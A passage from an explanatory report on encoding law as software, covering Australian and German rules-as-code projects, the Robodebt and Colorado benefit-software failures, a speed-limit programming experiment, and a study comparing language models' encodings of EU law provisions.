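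The New South Wales energy scheme was a much larger task. It rewards households and businesses for improvements that save energy. Its rules filled a 120-page policy document and change every year as new technology reaches the market. Code for Australia's *Rules As Code* describes how three of the organisation's fellows worked for six months, until July 2021, with the officials who write these rules.

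They found that officials and programmers needed something between the text and the code, and devised a technique called variable mapping. For each rule, the group writes down the inputs, the calculation and the output. An invented rule for replacing lamps shows the idea:

| Inputs | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lamps; 50 watts before, 20 watts after; 3,000 hours a year; 10 years | 100 × 30 W × 3,000 h × 10 | 90 megawatt-hours saved |

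An official who has never programmed can check such a row and notice, for example, that nobody has said who decides how long the lamp will last.

The fellows also built a dashboard where officials could try out scenarios and compare versions of the rules, and an interface that let other programs request calculations. They left the department a plan with 11 possible projects, rated against six criteria. Code for Australia claims in its account that the tools make compliance easier, but it does not compare them with the old way of working or report how much of the 120-page document the team encoded. The project is best seen as a prototype that officials found useful.

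### GovCMS, 2022 to 2026

The Australian federal government's main attempt at rules as code grew out of GovCMS, a Department of Finance service that runs government agencies' websites on the open-source software Drupal. In 2022 the department had Salsa Digital encode the COVID vaccination rules, which people had found confusing, and connect them to a web form. Salsa Digital's *GovCMS Rules-as-Code Proof-of-Concept Whitepaper* (2022) reports the result. The OECD's innovation observatory, OPSI, noted at the time that the department had not decided whether to use the method again.

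It did use it again. In March 2024 GovCMS began offering agencies small trials, which it called sandpits, usually of about two months each. By the end of 2025 it had worked with 13 agencies on 16 prototypes. The topics, which GovCMS (2025) lists, were narrow:

- estimating the final payments due to parliamentarians' staff, for example when their employer loses an election
- checking who qualifies for subsidised hearing services
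- checking the requirements for exporting agricultural products
- working out whether an importer of tobacco needs a permit
- checking compliance with the government's rules for overseeing its own technology investments

Each team wrote the rules in plain English, arranged them as a series of questions, encoded them in OpenFisca and built a web form in Drupal. GovCMS's *Turning policy in to logic* reports that encoding often exposed ambiguities and gaps in the policies, as the New Zealand team would have expected. The teams reused the plain-English statements on the results page to explain how the program had reached its answer. GovCMS also advises agencies to choose a small piece of law that suits the method. That is sensible, but it means the 16 prototypes provide little evidence about laws that don't suit it.

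On 27 August 2026, GovCMS announced that agencies could use rules as code on their live websites. According to The Drop Times' *GovCMS Makes Rules as Code Available in Production* (2026), a trade report, the rules are kept separate from the web pages, so an agency can update them when the law changes without rebuilding the site. GovCMS describes the release as Australia's first whole-of-government implementation.

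The first live use, a checker that determines whether an agency can join GovCMS, is more modest than the description. It applies the platform's own policy, and GovCMS has published the code for others to inspect. Nobody's pension or visa depends on the result, and an agency wrongly turned away could presumably contact GovCMS. The checker is a good first test of the software, but it provides no evidence about how the software would handle a disputed claim.

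GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)* promises citizens and businesses "the same authoritative answer" wherever they ask, but Australian law limits how authoritative a program's answer can be. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office sent a man a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum as full settlement of his debt, including interest. He paid it, but the office later demanded more interest. An official had produced the letter by entering details into a template. A majority of the Federal Court judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Some Australian statutes expressly let an agency use a computer to make decisions. Under other statutes, an official can use an encoded rule to find the likely result, but probably still has to make the decision.

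### Germany's three-year trial

German officials usually call rules as code "Law as Code". In November 2026 the conference of federal and state digital ministers adopted a plan for a three-year joint trial starting in early 2027. The federal digital ministry and the state of Thuringia developed the plan, and local authorities will also take part in the trial. According to the journalist René Hesse's *Gesetze als Programmcode* (2026), the plan includes a shared online workspace for writing and publishing encoded rules, a central office to coordinate the work and evaluate the results, and training for officials. Other states can contribute their own test cases.

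Building permits are the only test area already under way. Since October 2025 a Thuringian project, ReBasE, has combined rule-based logic with AI to check applications in the districts of Greiz and Saalfeld-Rudolstadt. The ministry reports that the project has successfully checked several dozen applications, but it does not say what counted as success or how often officials disagreed with the software.

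One method the trial may use is Rulemapping, which the federal innovation agency SPRIND supports. It turns a provision into a tree of conditions that both officials and software can follow. Part of a tree for a building permit might look like this:

```
the authority must grant the permit
    if ALL of these hold:
        distance to the boundary is at least 0.4 x wall height
            and at least 3 metres
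        the site has road access
        the building fits the character of its surroundings
```

Software can check the first condition from the plans because it sets a measurable distance, such as at least four metres from the boundary for a ten-metre wall. The last condition, that a building "fits the character of its surroundings", calls for judgement. It applies in built-up areas that have no detailed local plan. The trial is supposed to leave cases that involve discretion to people, but German lawyers do not count this condition as discretion, because the authority has no choice once the building fits, and a court can fully review whether it does. The organisers will therefore have to leave vague terms to people too, and somebody has to mark those terms in the tree.

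In the presentation *Law as Code*, Matthias Schmid (2026), the ministry official in charge of the subject, calls legal provisions essentially models of processes or decisions, and so basically algorithms. This is true of the boundary rule but describes the rule about surroundings poorly. His next steps are more cautious and include pilots in both drafting and administration, a tool for drafters in the federal ministries, and a comparison with other methods, including AI agents.

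### What anyone measured

The public or agencies can use only a few of these systems: the New South Wales gaming check, whatever part of SmartStart runs on encoded rules, and the GovCMS eligibility checker. The energy tools and the 16 sandpits were prototypes, although some may have become services since.

The agencies and their contractors promise consistency, lower costs and faster decisions, but their accounts include no error rate, measured saving or time per case. The clearest spending figure is from Germany, where the digital ministry (BMDS) invited bids in June 2026 for software to support drafting. *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (2026) caps spending at €4 million over four years, to be shared by up to three suppliers. The actual cost and any savings are not yet known.

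The Thuringian districts could supply the missing evidence by having officials decide a random half of the applications without the software, then comparing how long each half took and how many decisions were overturned on appeal. Several dozen applications are too few for this comparison, but three years of permits might be enough.

news.at's *Law as Code* reports that from 2022 to 2024 the Austrian chancellery and the University of Vienna tried to automate parts of an EU regulation on online access to public services. An OECD database now lists the project as inactive.

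### Is the code the law?

Suppose a programmer encodes the rates rebate but forgets the allowance for dependants. A homeowner with two dependants, an income of $36,000 and rates of $2,500 should get $310, but the program returns $185. The amount she is owed depends on the code's legal status.

| Status of the code | What the homeowner is owed |
|---|---|
| Parliament enacted it as the law | $185, until Parliament amends the code |
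| The government issued it as its official interpretation | $310, but she has to notice the error and challenge the government's figure |
| A private company wrote it | $310, and the company's figure never affected her entitlement |

Hardly anyone proposes that code replace the text of a statute as the binding law. In Austria, a parliamentary committee backed a motion in September 2026 asking the government for a report on Law as Code, and the motion's sponsors stated that the text of the statute would remain binding. Schmid describes the code as existing alongside the text.

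Most government projects fall under the second option, though they do not always describe it consistently. SPRIND's *Law as Code* calls for a "state-authorised" model of legal logic that would neither change the law nor decide individual cases. It also proposes that the state determine "with binding effect" how computers are to understand and apply the law. A model that binds only the software agencies use resembles an internal instruction to officials, but one that also binds citizens who read the statute differently changes the law for them. German judges are subject only to the law, so they could reject the official reading, but only in the cases that reach them.

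Besides the risk of error, Laurence Diver objects that code can limit interpretation. He distinguishes legality, in which citizens take part in working out what rules mean, from legalism, in which they simply obey commands. A written rule has to be interpreted when it is applied, and Diver regards this as part of what makes it law. People can argue about its meaning, officials have to justify their reading, and a court can change it as society changes. Self-executing code can alter someone's position before anyone has interpreted the rule. Even a web form limits the argument, because its designers have already chosen which questions matter. In the example, if the form never asks about dependants, the homeowner has nowhere to mention them.

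Diver thinks that some uses of encoded rules could strengthen legal protection, and he accepts that legal texts are often obscure and expensive to understand. He objects most strongly to code that makes decisions automatically, and much less to tools that help drafters find gaps before a law is passed. A program that shows its calculation may also help a homeowner who cannot afford a lawyer to dispute a decision.

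Jason Morris's *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning* (2020) bears on this objection. Morris, a Canadian lawyer who also studied computing, answered earlier critics of legal expert systems by arguing that an encoding should represent an interpretation of the law, not its correct meaning. A program can then be faithful to a reading that a court later rejects, just as a lawyer's opinion can be careful but wrong. In 2021, three New Zealand researchers, Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, reached a similar conclusion about official encodings.

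Morris tested what such an encoding can do on a Canadian copyright case, *Euro-Excellence v. Kraft* (2007). Kraft Canada tried to use its rights in the Toblerone logos to stop another firm from importing genuine Toblerone bars. The outcome depended on whether the copies of the logos would have infringed copyright if their maker had made them in Canada. The makers were Kraft Canada's European sister companies, which owned the copyright and so, on the lead opinion's reading, could not have infringed it. Kraft Canada lost. Morris encoded the rules, generated a large range of possible facts and searched them for situations with the same outcome. The program found three, including Kraft's. He already knew the case and was looking for this flaw, so the experiment shows that a drafter could search for a suspected problem. It does not show that the program would have revealed the flaw to someone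 who wasn't looking for it.

Calling an encoding an interpretation answers Diver's objection only if the people it affects can act on a different interpretation. A company that dislikes one compliance program can buy another or ask a lawyer, but a homeowner cannot choose a different government reading of the Rates Rebate Act. If the program also makes the payment, an on-screen notice that its result is only one interpretation will not get her the missing $125. She needs to see the rule the program applied and to have an official who can depart from it. Without these safeguards, an official encoding can stay wrong for years, as Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme did. The GovCMS trials met the first need by showing the plain-English rule beside the result, so that a user who thinks the rule misstates the law can quote it to the agency.

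## Robodebt and government software that departs from the statute

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid by the Department of Human Services, which pays social security benefits under the name Centrelink. Government lawyers had questioned whether the scheme's central rule was lawful before anyone programmed it. According to Justice Beach in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

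### Twenty-six equal fortnights

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a fortnight's benefit payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. But employers tell the tax office what they paid someone over a year or part of a year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's actual income in every fortnight.

Suppose Helen earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. The program below uses an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100:

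```python
def benefit(income):
    return max(0, 500 - 0.5 * max(0, income - 100))

earned = [2000] * 13 + [0] * 13
average = sum(earned) / 26

paid = sum(benefit(x) for x in earned[13:])
recalculated = 13 * benefit(average)
print(average, paid, recalculated, paid - recalculated)
```

The program prints 1000.0, 6500.0, 650.0 and 5850.0. Helen received A$6,500, all of it lawfully. With an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight she would have been entitled to only A$650, so the program calculates a debt of A$5,850. If another woman had earned A$2,000 in each fortnight she was on benefit, hidden it, and earned nothing for the rest of the year, her annual total would be the same as Helen's. The program would therefore calculate the same debt of A$5,850, although she would owe A$6,500.

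The first stage of the process would also have flagged Helen. By 2017, the department was multiplying a person's annual income by the share of the year they had spent on benefits and comparing the result with the income they had reported. For Helen, it would have compared A$13,000, half her annual income of A$26,000, with a reported income of zero.

Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Whiteford, who analysed the practice for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, explained on Austaxpolicy that it is therefore inaccurate for many people without standard full-time hours. This is particularly true of students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

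### Deanna Amato's debt

The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) describes how the department applied the method to Deanna Amato, a student who worked at a Melbourne café. In 2012 she received Austudy, a benefit for full-time students aged 25 or older, and reported her earnings for each fortnight. Five years later the department obtained her income for the tax year, A$24,811. It divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get an average of A$949.05 a fortnight.

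The department sent letters to an address that one former benefit recipient had left in 2014. She had no duty to update it, because she no longer received benefits. An official phoned her on 27 February 2018 and again the next morning, but she answered neither call. Less than an hour after the second call, the official decided to use her average income to calculate a debt. The department then demanded A$3,215.38, including a penalty, and in September it took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned of this from her accountant in January 2019.

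| Calculation | Income used | Overpayment claimed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Average of A$949.05 in every fortnight | A$2,924.28 |
| March 2019, after correcting the date her payments began | The same average | A$2,504.42 |
| August 2019 | Employer's and bank's records | A$1.48 |

The department obtained those records only after Amato sued. It wrote to the café and the bank on 9 July 2019, and both replied within two weeks. The same review found that the department had underpaid her by a total of A$486.64 in two other fortnights.

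Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, reports that the government conceded on 25 November 2019 that the averaged debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful. Two days later the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* reports that the orders described the conclusion that she owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

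### Five years of legal advice

In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the Act, advised that the Act required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might be inconsistent with it. According to the Royal Commission's account, quoted in the 2026 judgment, officials told two ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need a change in the law, but by early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. Its drafters avoided the problem by omitting any mention of averaging and falsely stating that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

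Warnings continued after the scheme began. Tribunals rejected averaging in many cases. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that in July 2017 a tax official asked the department to stop using the tax office's data until it had explained how it was using them. That month, the barrister Peter Hanks told a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging was unlawful, and the department's general counsel sent its secretary a summary of his talk.

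Officials also kept the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), concluded that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by leaving the advice out of a response. In 2018 the Department of Social Services obtained an opinion from the law firm Clayton Utz but did not urgently pass it on, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. In 2019 the Department of Human Services learned from government lawyers that the scheme was probably unlawful, but the scheme continued for months. The department dropped its claim against another recipient, Madeleine Masterton, which avoided a court ruling, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

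In 2020 the government cancelled every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister apologised, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) notes. A class action settled for A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new allegation that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to its legality.

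In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, without admitting liability (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). Justice Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. Most people who repaid an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. People whose relatives died after receiving such a debt can also claim if the debt contributed to the death and the claimant became mentally ill as a result.

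### What publishing the code would have shown

At least three decisions caused this harm. The department used a rule that contradicted the Act, made recipients disprove their debts, and removed staff from most of the process.

Publishing a faithful encoding of the Act would not necessarily have exposed the unlawful rule. In Helen's case the function `benefit` is correct and identical in both calculations. The error is in the line that computes `average`, before the code applies the benefit rule. The department calculated Amato's debt in the same way, by applying the Austudy income test to A$949.05 as though she had earned that amount. Anyone who tested a published benefit calculator with sample incomes would have found nothing wrong.

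In a Catala file, the code for the averaging step would have exposed the problem, because the line dividing by 366 would have had no provision of the Act above it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, one of which is that agencies using automated decisions should make their "business rules and algorithms" available to independent experts. This recommendation goes further than encoding the statute, and it would have covered the averaging step.

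Publication could have helped people like Amato, and the tribunals that heard their cases, see the error sooner. But the officials responsible already knew about the legal problem, and the scheme ran for more than two years after Hanks's talk in 2017. The Royal Commission therefore also recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that Cabinet ministers receive any legal advice on the point with the proposal. These requirements address the omission of 2015 more directly than any code could.

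A formula for calculating benefits does not specify who has to prove a person's income. In Robodebt the burden fell on the recipient, and a logic program could represent this as:

```
x owes the difference
    if x's averaged income exceeds the income x reported
    and not [x has explained the difference]
```

If a program treats a claim as false whenever it cannot prove it, a letter sent to an old address is enough to create a debt. "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" corrects this reversal of the burden of proof in its rule on abandoned infants, whereas the department's instructions required it. Staff could not rely on the earnings Amato had reported in 2012 unless they confirmed them with her again in a conversation. Encoding the whole debt process would have made the reversal easy to see, but encoding only the entitlement rules would have left it out.

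Encoding the rules would not have shown how many people checked the results. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the department wanted to start as many debt reviews in a week as it usually completed in a year. The Royal Commission identified the removal of human intervention as a key factor in the harm. Yet an official did handle Amato's case, looking through her records and telephoning twice before following instructions to treat the average as accurate enough. Human checks would have helped if staff had been allowed to reject the average or required to ask the employer first.

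Terry Carney, an Australian scholar of social security law, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since Robodebt give individuals better protection but do little about the more powerful structural reasons for such schemes.

### Colorado's nine hundred rules

Colorado's benefits software departed from the law mostly through mistakes. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. The software decided who qualified for food stamps and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Among other errors, it:

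- refused Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised
- refused Medicaid to pregnant women whom federal law covered
- stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law
- gave food stamps to students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required

The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Caseworkers who noticed the errors entered fictitious data to get around them. Citron's figure comes from the state's own notes on corrections, so it doesn't show how many people each wrong rule affected.

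A published encoding would have been more useful here than in Australia. A lawyer who compared the cancer rule with the statute would have found that the code imposed a limit the law did not contain, and the state had no reason to defend that limit. Even so, the state did not correct the rule until March 2007, nearly two years after a Denver newspaper described the problem in May 2005.

Citron argues that programmers who build such systems make new rules, whether or not they intend to. When an American agency wants to adopt a binding rule, it must usually publish a proposal and let the public comment. In Colorado, a programmer could bypass that procedure and impose an income limit on cancer patients by entering it in a table. Australian officials had reported that averaging needed an amendment to the Act, which Parliament would have had to debate and pass. The department programmed the average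 without one, and the effect on recipients was the same as if the Act had been amended, until the government conceded that the debts were unlawful.

### Reasoning that the software leaves out

Software can also change how a law is applied when every rule in it matches the law. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, which the US Social Security Administration requires examiners to use when they first decide a disability claim. A regulation sets out five steps for deciding whether someone is disabled, and the tool did not change them. But it determines which options examiners see on each screen and the order in which they consider the evidence. It also produces the standard explanation that judges read if the claimant appeals. If the screens make a lawful line of reasoning hard to use, it won't appear in the explanation,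 and a judge has no reason to ask why it is missing.

Talbert's main example is a change that stopped examiners from inadvertently using one of the agency's medical-vocational rules to decide a claim. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was preventing a mistake. Talbert gives no figures for how many decisions changed, so his example serves more as a warning than as evidence of harm.

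Talbert has stronger evidence from immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the "release" recommendation from software that assesses whether to detain people, and he cites a study estimating that this cut releases by half. The change resembles the railway barrier in multi-agent systems, since an official can't choose an option that the screen doesn't offer. Checking each remaining option against the statute would reveal no error, because each is lawful. Talbert proposes that agencies disclose how such tools restrict the reasoning available to officials. He also proposes that agencies consider whether they must invite public comment before making a change that substantially alters that reasoning or the outcomes.

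Both remedies depend on someone having written the rules down. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that American state agencies are experimenting with AI for administering benefits, and that one agency claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Colorado could eventually find and correct its cancer rule because the rule was an entry in a table. If a system has learned the rules itself, the agency may have no such entry to correct and would have to look for errors by testing the system's decisions on cases with known answers.

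## Experiments in which many people or models encode the same rule

Colorado's wrong rules plainly contradicted the statutes, but many programming choices are harder to judge because the legal text allows more than one. Researchers can find these choices by having several people encode the same rule independently and comparing the results.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In April 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which later became a chapter of the book *Robot Law*. Hartzog was a law professor, and the other three taught at West Point, the US military academy. They tested a speed limit, which looks about as easy to encode as any law, since, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* points out, a speeding case requires no proof of what the driver knew or intended.

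The researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and prepared a second file with the speed limits. They gave both files to 52 programmers. Each programmer worked alone on a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that they were computer science students with two weeks for the task, and that they worked under different instructions:

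- One group had to implement the letter of the law.
- Another had to implement its intent, which could mean tolerating minor infractions.
- A third received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, and the researchers also explained it to them in person.

The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The specification reduced this variation in the group that received it but did not eliminate it.

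To see how such a spread arises, suppose a sensor takes one speed reading per second where the limit is 65 miles per hour, and records 63, 66, 67, 64, 66, 72, 71, 66, 64 and 65.

| How the program issues tickets | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 6 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| The same, but a dip of one second does not end a stretch | 1 |
| One for each stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
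| One for each stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

The choice between the first three rows doesn't arise when a police officer measures a car's speed once, but it matters a great deal with continuous data, where ten minutes of slight speeding produce 600 readings.

The last two rows raise the question of when to enforce a speed limit. Police usually allow drivers 5 to 10 mph above the limit before they write a ticket, but a driver at 66 has still broken the law. The results therefore probably overstate how much the programmers disagreed about what a speed limit means, since part of the spread concerns when to enforce it. Someone who automates tickets has to settle both questions, and the students had no legal training for either.

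The recording also showed that the car exceeded the limit on hills even though the driver had set the cruise control to exactly the limit. A strict program would fine such a driver. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers asked the programmers afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would accept it if she could build in an exception for herself.

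The researchers concluded that governments should be wary of outsourcing such code, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide even seemingly minor details. They also suggested creating a body to set standards for automated enforcement and letting anyone inspect the code. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) went further, arguing that a government that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement in another, because a program needs every decision about context in advance, whereas an officer can decide at the roadside. Code can still include some tolerance, but someone has to choose how much. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

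### Australian copyright law

The speed-limit programmers could not consult one another, but members of a team encoding a whole statute have to, so that the rules for its different parts fit together. Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025) observe in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* that this has been very hard to achieve in large projects.

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, reported an experiment in which several people with legal training spent two weeks encoding the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act 1968. Governatori, who led the telecommunications trial, was on the team. The coders first had to choose what the team called "atoms", the basic statements from which they would build their rules. Section 40 of the Act, for example, provides that a fair dealing with a work for the purpose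 of research or study does not infringe copyright. Two coders might write:

```
coder 1:  fair_dealing_for_research_or_study(x)   =>  not infringement(x)

coder 2:  fair_dealing(x), purpose_research(x)    =>  not infringement(x)
          fair_dealing(x), purpose_study(x)       =>  not infringement(x)
```

The coders agree about the law, but a program comparing their rules would find no condition in common. The language models that translated the telecommunications code had the same problem with names. Witt and colleagues found that the encodings became significantly more similar when the coders agreed on the atoms before working separately.

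The team's fuller account, *Encoding legislation* (2023), recommends both technical validation and legal review. In technical validation, people and software test whether the rules follow the conventions of the coding language. Legal review checks whether the rules match the meaning of the statute. Technical validation made the coders' rules significantly more similar, but the coders still ran into problems that only legal review could settle, including ambiguous sentence structure and provisions whose meaning depends on other parts of the Act or on other texts.

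The second check is needed because similarity is weak evidence of accuracy. Coders who adopt the same list of atoms will write more similar rules even if the list omits something, and some of the gain in similarity comes from using the same names. The two versions of section 40 above, on the other hand, look different but decide every case the same way. Comparing the decisions avoids both problems with names, and a solver can do it.

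### Comparing encodings by their outcomes

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, applied this idea to encodings by language models. They chose ten provisions of European Union law, four from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the others on subjects such as consumer protection, state aid and AI. Each provision had to contain several nested conditions, be mostly readable on its own, and lead to a yes-or-no result, such as whether the data processing is lawful.

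Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each encoded all ten provisions once, for a total of 90 encodings. Each encoding is a tree of conditions joined by "and" or "or", much like the German building-permit tree. The nine encodings of each provision form 36 pairs, so there are 360 pairs in total.

Vernie and Grabmair explain the comparison with an invented rule on keeping personal data. An organisation may keep the data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule then lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired and that the person has requested erasure, without saying whether one is enough. Two encodings might read:

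```
A:  may keep  if  legal_basis and not (expired or  requested)
B:  may keep  if  legal_basis and not (expired and requested)
```

The program then finds the disagreements in four steps:

1. It asks the solver for any combination of facts on which A and B give different answers. The solver might return "legal basis, period expired, no request".
2. It removes each fact in turn and checks whether A and B still disagree whatever the value of that fact. Here it has to keep all three facts, but in a large encoding most facts make no difference and drop out, so one short pattern can stand for thousands of cases.
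3. It excludes this pattern and asks again. The solver returns "legal basis, period not expired, erasure requested".
4. It excludes this pattern too. The solver reports that no disagreement remains, so the list is complete.

A person could check the eight combinations of three facts by hand, but thirty facts have more than a billion combinations. Finally, a language model turns a pattern into a story that a lawyer can judge. In this example, a hospital holds records whose retention period expired last month, and the patient has not asked the hospital to erase them. Under A the hospital must delete the records, and under B it may keep them.

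The solver can only compare encodings that use the same facts, but the models chose their own, so Claude Opus 4.6 first matched the conditions that express the same concept. If one encoding splits "erasure requested" into different ways of making the request and the other does not, the program compares them at the level of "erasure requested" and ignores the detail below it. Coverage is the share of the two encodings that remains in the comparison.

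### Why half of the pairs differed

Among pairs with coverage below 0.4, 89% were equivalent, meaning that both encodings gave the same answer in every possible case. This was because the comparison included too little of either encoding for their answers to differ. The researchers dropped these pairs and kept the other 304, only about half of which were equivalent.

Equivalence is a strict standard. A single "and" in place of an "or", as in the data-retention rule, makes two encodings inequivalent even if they agree on almost every case that arises in practice. Vernie and Grabmair also chose provisions with complicated conditions, so simpler law would probably produce fewer differences.

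Sharing more structure did not make two encodings agree more. Among the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage, 42% were equivalent, and coverage had almost no correlation with the number of disagreements (0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1). Some pairs disagreed on a single pattern of facts, while describing one pair's disagreements took 58,283 patterns. Two encodings can contain the same legal concepts in nearly the same arrangement and still decide many cases differently.

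The rate of disagreement also varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's encodings differed from the other model's in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5's in 32%. These rates do not measure quality, since a model that disagrees with all the others may be the only one that read the provision correctly. Each model encoded each provision only once, so the study cannot separate differences between models from variation between runs of the same model.

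### Police use of racial categorization

Vernie and Grabmair grouped the disagreements by where in the encodings they began, and selected 148 representative cases. One concerns Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as facial measurements, to infer their race, religion or other sensitive traits. The provision exempts the labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets", or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

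In the test case, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from the geometry of people's faces. Nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. Whether the Act prohibits the system depends on how an encoding joins the two parts of the exemption:

| How the exemption works | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement is enough on its own | Not prohibited | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Qwen 3.5 |
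| The data must also be lawfully acquired | Prohibited | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7, Mistral Large 3 |

The ninth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote an encoding in which this choice did not arise.

People who work on the Act disagree about the same sentence, specifically whether "lawfully acquired" also governs the words after "or". The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one illustration of a single exemption, while the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argues that the wording supports a narrower reading. Vernie and Grabmair take no side. In 1957, Layman Allen wanted lawyers to use logical notation to remove this kind of ambiguity.

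However, the four models that reached "prohibited" may not have encoded the narrower reading well. Claude's encoding grants the exemption only if all its conditions hold. If those are the two conditions in the test case, a photo archive that labels its own lawfully acquired pictures would lose the exemption because it is not a police force, although the text seems to protect it. Agreement with an encoding's answer in one case is weak evidence that the rest of the encoding is right, as Vernie and Grabmair warn.

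### An unfair gym contract

Another case exposed a clear mistake. Under Article 3 of the EU directive on unfair contract terms, a term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A term always counts as not individually negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore could not influence it. A business that claims it did negotiate a standard term has to prove it.

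In the test case, Maria is signing up at a gym when the manager improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. She has no chance to change it, and the manager cannot prove that they negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's encoding treats a term as not negotiated only if the business drafted it in advance and also fails to prove negotiation. The gym wrote this clause on the spot, so under that encoding it is not unfair. In the encodings by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, either condition is enough, so the clause is unfair.

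Vernie and Grabmair judge Kimi's version wrong, because the rule on proof protects the consumer and does not add a requirement she must meet. The text is clear here, unlike in the police system case, but the solver reports both cases in the same form, so a lawyer has to read the provision to tell them apart.

GLM-5.1 reached the right answer but also made a mistake. Like Kimi, it treated the two conditions as a full definition of "not individually negotiated", whereas the article gives drafting in advance only as one case in which a term always meets that description. The simplest reason to protect Maria is that nobody negotiated the clause with her. Comparing the two encodings could not reveal this error because both contained it.

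### Errors the comparison cannot find

The method's most serious limit is that it can't detect errors that all the encodings share. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well misread a provision in the same way, and the solver would then report perfect agreement. Human coders who agree on a list of atoms run a similar risk.

The matching can also contain errors. For three of the provisions, Vernie and Grabmair had three models each match the same encodings five times, and only Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent on all three provisions. Even so, it sometimes treated two conditions as different when the researchers would have matched them. They could not measure its accuracy, because no agreed set of correct matches exists, and two lawyers asked to produce one would probably disagree.

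The models saw only the text of a single article. A lawyer would also consult definitions elsewhere in the same law, official guidance and court decisions, which might resolve some of the disagreements. The language model that wrote the stories may have misstated the facts that the solver found, and the researchers did not check this separately.

### Cases for a lawyer to decide

Disagreement among encodings is a rough measure of how much interpretation a rule needs, because mistakes also cause disagreement. Vernie and Grabmair do not report how many of their 148 cases were real ambiguities and how many were errors like Kimi's. Research on American tax law has instead tested whether models give the right answer in cases with known results. Comparing encodings requires no known answers, so an agency could do it before a new law comes into force.

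The list of disagreements is probably more useful than the count. Vernie and Grabmair limited it to 25 representative cases per provision, few enough for a lawyer to read. They suggest also applying the method to encodings written by people, or to a statute before and after an amendment to look for unintended effects. The method might also have found the error about overseas families that the French researchers' test households missed. A solver able to handle both their program and the state's simulator would have returned a one-child overseas family with a high income as a case where the two disagree.

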